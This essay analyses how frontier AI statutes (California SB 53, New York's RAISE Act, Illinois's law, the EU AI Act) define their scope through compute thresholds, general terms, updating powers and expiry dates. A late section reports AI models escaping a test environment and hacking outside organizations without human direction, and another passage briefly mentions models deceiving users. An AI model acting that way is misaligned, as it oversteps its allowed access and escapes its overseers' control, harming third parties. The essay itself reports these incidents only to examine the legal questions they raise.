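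The reference to crimes is a version of Koops's functional equivalence, because legislators borrowed existing categories instead of inventing offenses for AI. However, murder and theft depend partly on what a person intended, so someone will have to decide how intent applies to a model. "Meaningful human oversight" is about as open to interpretation as "meaningful human control" in the debate about weapons.

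Developers must report any "critical safety incident," a term defined more narrowly in places than its name suggests. Theft of a frontier model's numerical parameters, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury or leads to another listed incident. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

The companies have the most discretion. A large developer's framework has to describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, but the laws don't set a limit on acceptable risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

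Legislators therefore left much of the main policy question to the regulated companies, not to courts or agencies. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. Publicity may discourage this, since the developer has to publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days.

New York requires slightly more than California, because a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Illinois goes further. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must report whether the developer substantially complied. These audits should expose a company that ignores its framework, but they are less likely to help if the framework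 is weak.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act uses a general term and treats training compute as evidence that a model meets it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities," which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold.

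Systemic risk is a broad idea. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that the Commission views models with systemic risk as ones that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. There is no minimum number of deaths and no closed list of dangerous acts. Providers must evaluate their models, test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

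The threshold is only a presumption, so a provider above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to a passage of the act quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

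The European law can therefore reach a small, cheap model that turns out to be dangerous, which the American definitions can't. But developers have less certainty, because they may learn only from a Commission decision that the stricter rules apply to them. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has new reasons, and requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models it considers to have systemic risk.

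### How a compute threshold works

Developers can estimate the computation a training run needs with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token.

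A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is close to the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The EU would presume that such a model has systemic risk, but California, New York and Illinois would not count it as a frontier model. A model of the same size would cross the states' threshold if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

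Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can tell before training starts whether the law will apply. The formula uses the size of the model and the amount of data, both of which the developer chooses in advance. The developer usually can't predict exactly what the model will be able to do. The noise limit of 50 decibels gives similar certainty about whether the law applies, although decibels measure the nuisance itself and computation is only a rough proxy for danger.

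The compute threshold still leaves some cases unclear. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes it, and another spends 10^24 FLOP modifying it. Under SB 53, the original training run counts when classifying a model, but a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. The second company is therefore probably not a frontier developer, although its modified model may be just as capable as the original.

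### How the number ages

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers use more compute in training. If a company's training runs grew fourfold each year, for example, they would go from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in less than two years and reach 10^26 in less than four. The company's models might be no closer to the frontier by then, because its competitors' training runs would have grown too.

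This has already happened with the European threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, by June 2025. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) gave a similar count for May 2026 and described it as more than double the earlier one. This looks like a confusion of models with developers, and the true number was probably higher by then. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), by a journalist who covers EU technology policy, predicted that tens of models would cross the threshold within months and noted that it reflects the technology of 2023.

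The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, while the threshold for presuming that a model has them stays at 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation. A model that was among the best in the world in 2023 may now be ordinary, yet the law still presumes that a new model trained with the same amount of computation matches the most advanced ones. Providers can dispute the presumption, but the Commission must then review each provider's arguments.

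FISA's rule on cables and the US computer crime law widened in the same way. Compute thresholds can also become too narrow, because developers can make models more capable without using much more training compute.

Distillation is probably the clearest example. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of even the European threshold. If a much larger model generated some of that data, the smaller one may gain many of its abilities, but the formula does not count the computation used to train the larger model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek improved smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters then beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

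Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is a less straightforward case because the state laws expressly count the compute used for it. But a fairly small amount can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, even though its training remained well below both thresholds.

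The thresholds also exclude the computation used to run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it first generates a long chain of reasoning, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a million tokens of reasoning would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Training took about 45 million times as much. A user who runs the model for longer may therefore get better results than its training compute would suggest.

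The general terms in the state laws don't fully compensate for this. A large developer's framework must cover its frontier models, but a distilled model below 10^26 FLOP doesn't count as a frontier model, even if the same company made it. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but don't require it. California's whistleblower protections are broader because they cover warnings about catastrophic risks from any foundation model a frontier developer works on.

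California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53's opening findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." Ohm would probably approve, since the findings openly leave a new problem for the legislature to decide.

### Who can change the thresholds

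The four laws give officials different amounts of power to update them:

| Law | Specific terms | General terms | Who can update it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, $500 million in revenue | Foundation model, catastrophic risk | A state department recommends and the legislature decides | First recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | An office recommends changes to the law and can make rules under it | First report due in January 2028 |
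| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | An agency recommends and the legislature decides | First report due by January 1, 2029 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | High impact capabilities, systemic risk | The Commission can amend the threshold and designate models | Threshold unchanged in the July 2026 text |

California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it can only advise. According to a 2024 analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state agency itself update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

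SB 53 also limits what the department is likely to recommend by requiring it to consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders could check that it applies. The first two considerations favor a compute threshold over a test of what a model can do. The third favors it less clearly, because outsiders often have to guess how much computation a company used. The annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

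The office that writes New York's reports, which is part of the state's financial regulator, may use them to recommend changes to any part of the law. It can also make rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could probably use this power to ask large developers for more information after an incident. Using it to replace 10^26 with another number would be harder to justify, because the legislature wrote that number into the statute.

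Illinois has the weakest arrangement for keeping its definitions current. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), directed the state's technology department to review definitions and standards and recommend updates. Under the law that passed, the emergency management agency publishes a yearly report on incidents and other developments, with "recommended updates to this Act, if any." The act does not give the agency general rulemaking power like New York's.

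Of these bodies, only the Commission can change the number itself. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within a few months. Even some critics of neutral drafting accept this kind of open delegation, in which legislators name the body that decides, tell it what to consider and keep a veto.

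### What officials have done so far

The European Commission (2025) convened outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to study how to classify general-purpose models, and one of their six reports deals with training compute thresholds. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the Commission's compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which would help the Commission deal with models that the threshold doesn't capture.

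Bertuzzi reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. EU legislators amended other parts of the AI Act in July but did not change the threshold, and the official text of July 27 still sets it at 10^25. Even if the Commission had adopted a delegated act soon afterwards, Parliament and the Council would have needed time to consider it, so a new threshold could hardly have applied for long by December.

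The delay is partly understandable, because companies were preparing for enforcement to begin in August and a late change would have made the law less predictable just as they had to comply. But the Commission's record suggests that giving an agency a quick way to update a law does not ensure a quick update. Requests for updates may also be one-sided, since a company newly caught by an outdated threshold has good reason to press for a higher one, while a company whose distilled model falls below it has no reason to complain.

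The state reviews have produced much less evidence, since none of their first deadlines had arrived by early December 2026. New York is still building the office that must study the subject. The office made its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). It has since opened registration for large developers, and in November the attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

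New York's legislature made the biggest change to any of these definitions so far when it rewrote the RAISE Act before the law took effect. This shows that legislators can revise a frontier AI statute quickly when the governor wants them to. But the revision made New York's law more like California's and removed the one provision aimed at distillation, so it did not make the law fit the technology better.

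The laws don't expire or require legislators to review them, but they do require large developers to revisit their own documents regularly. Developers have to renew their registration every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes. They also have to review their safety frameworks annually.

In the EU, the Commission's power to issue delegated acts lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. An express sunset works the opposite way, and Illinois legislators had an example in the public records law they amended to protect AI incident reports. That law's exemption for license plate reader data ends on July 1, 2028.

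## What the arguments imply for frontier AI laws

Most scholars in this debate wrote about surveillance, copyright or ordinary product safety, many of them before any frontier AI statute existed. Dickinson discusses AI directly, but Ohm's 2010 article is about police powers, and his conclusions are harder to apply to businesses.

### Who fills in the details

The complaint that vague wording leaves decisions to others applies well to the state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a minimal safety framework that describes its practices in general terms. State officials have no realistic way to demand more.

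He expects similar trouble with the audits Illinois will require. AI companies will pay the auditors, and the law requires only that audits follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Auditors may therefore compete to offer the easiest audits.

Bullock still thinks California was right to begin with light duties. If legislators had written detailed testing requirements in 2025, they might well have chosen tests that were useless a year later. He would rather have Congress let a federal agency set minimum standards.

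Old general laws can give officials even more discretion. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing system, based on powers that nobody designed for frontier AI.

Ohm's warning about surveillance seems to apply here. Officials used an old power in a new way, and Congress never debated whether the most capable models should need a license. A defender of general wording could answer that officials could act at once when they believed they had found a serious danger. A statute on AI models might have covered only the dangers its drafters had foreseen.

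Dickinson would prefer fewer new laws, whether technology-specific or neutral. He points to more than 150 federal AI bills in a single two-year Congress and warns that early rules tend to protect established companies. That warning applies less to the frontier statutes, which put their main duties on the largest developers. He is also concerned that early rules remain in force after the designs they were written for have changed. This concern is more relevant, since compute thresholds date from a time when developers improved models mainly by making training runs bigger.

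### Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, combined a specific trigger with a general duty. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the final version would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms," such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so.

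Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill covered too much, because it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

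Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and he said any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

Newsom's point about small models has held up well, given what developers have since achieved through distillation and reinforcement learning. His point about keeping pace is less convincing as a reason for the veto, because SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its definition. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but does not let an agency update the definition. But SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, so a crude definition does less harm there.

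Regulating how people use a model also has problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that regulated AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. It defined such decisions so broadly that a small business might have needed to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, since an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. Rules on use also work poorly against a model that deceives its users, because the users can't see what went wrong in training.

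Regulating dangerous abilities directly is also difficult. If a law applied to developers only after they found that their models could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, they would have a reason not to look for such abilities.

### The case for a clear trigger

A compute threshold avoids that problem, because a developer can't escape the law by not knowing what its model can do. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can track the resources that large training runs need. The amount of computation has also roughly predicted what a new model will be able to do, which gives governments time to prepare. And the burden falls on large companies that can afford it. State Senator Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 on similar grounds, saying its spending thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety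 bill* (2024).

Caputo also saw growing evidence that the era of ever-larger initial training runs was ending, which would undermine much of this case. The general problem is that a legal rule can rely unsuccessfully on a proxy, which the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, calls "governance misspecification". Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

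Even a numerical threshold is certain only if the law specifies which computation developers have to count. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the training run that produces its final model, 3 × 10^25 on a discarded experimental branch, and 2 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model. Counting only the final run puts the model well below a threshold of 10^26, while counting everything gives 1.1 × 10^26 and puts it above.

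*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches would let developers manipulate their compute totals. It also proposes counting the larger "teacher" models used in distillation. That would reduce the biggest gap in the state thresholds but would require much more detailed records.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states with similar statutes might answer such questions differently, so a model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another. They also ask whether a new model should count if an existing frontier model designed its architecture. Legislators can answer these questions in advance, but each answer makes the law longer and ties it more closely to current methods.

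### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main trigger for regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say legislators could count spending on computing power instead.

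A spending threshold is specific about who must comply but neutral about how a company builds its models. If developers switched from large training runs to some other method, the law would still cover the companies spending the most. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revising much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without technical training would also find it easier to understand.

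One argument for regulating AI companies, and not only their models, is that these companies resemble banks. A regulator can examine a drug before it goes on sale, and the finished drug usually doesn't become more dangerous because the manufacturer's management gets worse. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. A law that covered only the properties of individual models wouldn't address either problem.

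Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, so if they must publish a report with each new release, disputes can arise about whether an update is big enough to count. A company-based law could instead require reports at regular intervals, plus an extra one before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

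A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this as they do in banking, by looking at who controls a group of companies. This would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

The more serious objection is that a small company could build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, though they think the leading companies would still need their own rules. Their proposal therefore doesn't resolve Newsom's objection about small models.

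The state laws already go partway toward this approach, since their heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. But a revenue test would not cover the start-up described earlier, which trains a frontier model before selling anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover that start-up once it spent more than $1 billion on research in a year.

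The text would still need interpretation because it defines the relevant research partly by the aim of producing models with reasoning abilities comparable to those of "typical human cognition." A company close to the threshold could argue that some of its projects had a more modest aim.

### Proposals with an expiry date

The most prominent recent proposal for an expiry date in American AI law would apply it to a ban on state legislation, not to duties for AI companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

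The proposal followed other attempts to limit state laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank, says a moratorium pauses the states' authority without requiring a federal standard in its place. Bullock describes the moratorium that some members of Congress supported in 2025 as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing." According to Koonin (2026), the White House then sought to override state AI laws through an executive order in December 2025 and a legislative framework in March 2026.

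The 2026 draft offers more in exchange for blocking state laws. It would create federal rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, and let agencies set the details. Bullock calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but he opposes the draft as written because it would block too many state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor also objected.

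The draft makes the choice between specific and neutral wording unusually important. It would leave "generally applicable" state laws and common-law remedies in place, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains. A state could still apply its ordinary negligence law to an AI developer, but not a statute written for AI developers. States would therefore have to regulate AI development roughly as Dickinson recommends for three years.

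Courts would have to decide which laws "specifically regulate" development. Bullock says no existing federal law uses that phrase to override state laws. He expects judges to look at what a state law does as well as what it says, because the Supreme Court did so in a case about meat. It held that a California ban on certain sales worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. State laws on chatbots and children might therefore be overridden if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

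If the three-year preemption lapsed, states would regain their power to regulate AI development. AI companies that wanted one national standard would have to ask Congress for an extension, while supporters of state regulation could wait. This may be fairer than many sunset clauses, because the burden of seeking renewal falls on companies with plenty of money for lobbying.

An expiry date on SB 53 would have the opposite effect. Once the law expired, companies would no longer have to publish safety frameworks, and whistleblowers would lose its protections. People harmed by a model could still sue for negligence, but the public would lose information that might have prevented the harm. Developers who disliked the law would only have to block its renewal to end it.

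Bullock worries mainly about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more dangerous. Because federal laws are so hard to pass, he thinks the country could be left with an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely. The three-year limit partly addresses this, since states could act again in about 2030. But Congress has often extended temporary laws without reconsidering them, so it might extend this one too.

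**Whether three years is too long.** Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites research on how long a software task can be before AI systems fail at it half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take people, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Three years contain about 5.1 such periods:

2^(36/7) ≈ 35

If the trend continued, AI systems could complete tasks about 35 times as long by the time Congress had to reconsider the law. Even with a one-year limit, task length would more than triple before then. Task length is only one measure of ability, and the trend might speed up or slow down, but a law that suits AI systems at the start of a three-year period could easily be unsuitable by the end.

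Shorter time limits also have drawbacks. Legislators need time to collect evidence and negotiate, and companies may not invest in complying with a law that could expire within months. Judging by the surveillance and cybersecurity laws, Congress would probably respond to very frequent deadlines mostly by postponing them.

Ohm prefers laws that lapse when the facts change rather than on a fixed date. Legislators could similarly require a review after a particular event, such as the first serious incident caused by a model below the compute threshold. They would not have to guess how fast AI will develop, but someone would have to decide whether the event had happened, and the review would come only after something had gone wrong.

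### The dispute over hacking during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said its Claude models had hacked into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Senior officials said on July 31 that both companies had briefed the European Commission, according to Foo (2026).

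It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers these tests. Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

The drafters seem to have been thinking of laboratory experiments and planned trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI's models began in a contained test and then reached another company's systems. The word "testing" fits almost any technology, but the exemption makes most sense if a test stays where the developer puts it. Bennett Moses's point about hidden assumptions, made long before these incidents, therefore applies to AI too.

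Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think the exemption puts the tests beyond the law's reach. Others disagree, including Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks. He told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

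The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon. He thinks legislators will have to update the act if the exemption covers such incidents.

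The year before, Pistillo had examined the closely related question of whether the act covers models that a company uses only internally. He considers the question open, but reads the act as generally covering such models, except those built solely for scientific research. In his reading, it arguably doesn't cover testing before the company puts a model to internal use.

He also notes that providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission may be considering a similar argument. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

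SB 53 is clearer on this point because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models, so a company in California can't argue that the law applies only after release. But a lawyer could still ask whether testing a model counts as internal use, and a break-in that injured nobody might not qualify as a critical safety incident.

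The Commission has taken time to apply the general wording. By early September it had asked more than 30 AI companies for information. It later decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In early December it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

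More than four months after the first disclosure, companies still did not know whether the Commission would treat such tests as exempt. That supports the complaint that people learn what a general rule requires only after they have acted. But general wording gives the Commission a basis for investigating. If the act had applied only to "publicly released chatbots," these incidents would clearly have fallen outside it.

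### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU amended the AI Act's list of prohibited practices to include a specific ban on AI tools that create fake nude pictures of real people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) refers to an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition." The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission.

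The ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended for these purposes. It also may not sell a more general system if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" steps to prevent this. A user breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make such material.

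This prohibition is drafted more carefully than a ban on "nudification apps" would have been. It names AI but defines the prohibited systems by what they produce, which is close to Casey and Lemley's advice to regulate verbs instead of nouns. A developer can't avoid the ban by changing the model's architecture or calling the product a photo editor. The drawback is some uncertainty about what counts as a reasonable safeguard, and the answer will change as safeguards improve.

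How long legislators took depends on when the problem began:

| Starting point | Date | Time until the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, an early nudification app, attracts wide attention | June 2019 | About seven and a half years |
| The AI Act enters into force without the ban | August 2024 | 28 months |
| Parliament and the Council adopt the ban | July 2026 | Just under five months |

The regulation explains the ban by pointing to developments since the AI Act's adoption, including the widespread use of these systems. But DeepNude appeared five years before the original act entered into force, so legislators could have included a ban then. Specific drafting worked in that legislators later addressed the gap openly, but it did not help people whose pictures had been misused in the meantime, unless another law protected them.

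Dickinson could argue that such laws were enough. The regulation acknowledges that the same conduct may violate criminal law and that individuals may have remedies under national law. Those laws are most useful against the person who makes or shares a picture. The new ban also applies to the company that supplies the tool, and it makes clearer what that company must prevent.

The date also matters for the testing dispute, because Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment on July 8, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators had just finished revising the act and would have to amend it again to clarify the research exemption. They were able to add the nudification ban partly because a wider bill on the AI Act was already in progress.

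### Four ways to write a frontier AI law

| Design | Example | Main argument in its favor | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | SB 1047's duty of reasonable care | It can cover dangers that nobody foresaw | Courts, officials and companies decide what it means |
| Specific trigger | 10^26 FLOP in the state laws | Developers know in advance whether they must comply | It misses dangerous models that took little compute to train |
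| Specific trigger with updating power | The EU's compute threshold | A named body can respond faster than a legislature | That body may be slow or come under industry influence |
| Specific rule with expiry | The three-year ban on state laws in the federal draft | Its supporters have to justify it again | The result of a lapse may be worse than the rule |

Dickinson's arguments support a general duty, especially one that courts already know how to apply. Concerns about fair warning and vague delegation support a specific trigger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based test is a variation on such a trigger. Greenberg's work on copyright and Bennett Moses's more general preference for leaving details to agencies both support giving an agency power to update the categories. Gersen's arguments support an expiry date, as do Ohm's, less directly.

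Legislators also have to choose who gets the power to update the rules. One option is a self-regulatory organization, a body run largely by the industry under government supervision. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American securities firms, as a model that keeps pace with the industry. Lawfare describes a version in which all frontier developers would have to follow the organization's rules, but could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body. Ohm's argument suggests another objection, that elected legislators would have even less reason to return to the subject.

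A law can also combine these designs by putting an expiry date on the number alone. Suppose the EU's presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP expired every two years unless the Commission renewed or changed it. If the Commission missed the deadline, the general definition of a model with systemic risk would still apply, but officials would have to show that each model met it. That would give them a strong reason to update the number on time. The same clause would be dangerous in California, where the number is part of the definition of a frontier model. If the number lapsed without a replacement, it might be unclear whether the law still applied to anyone.
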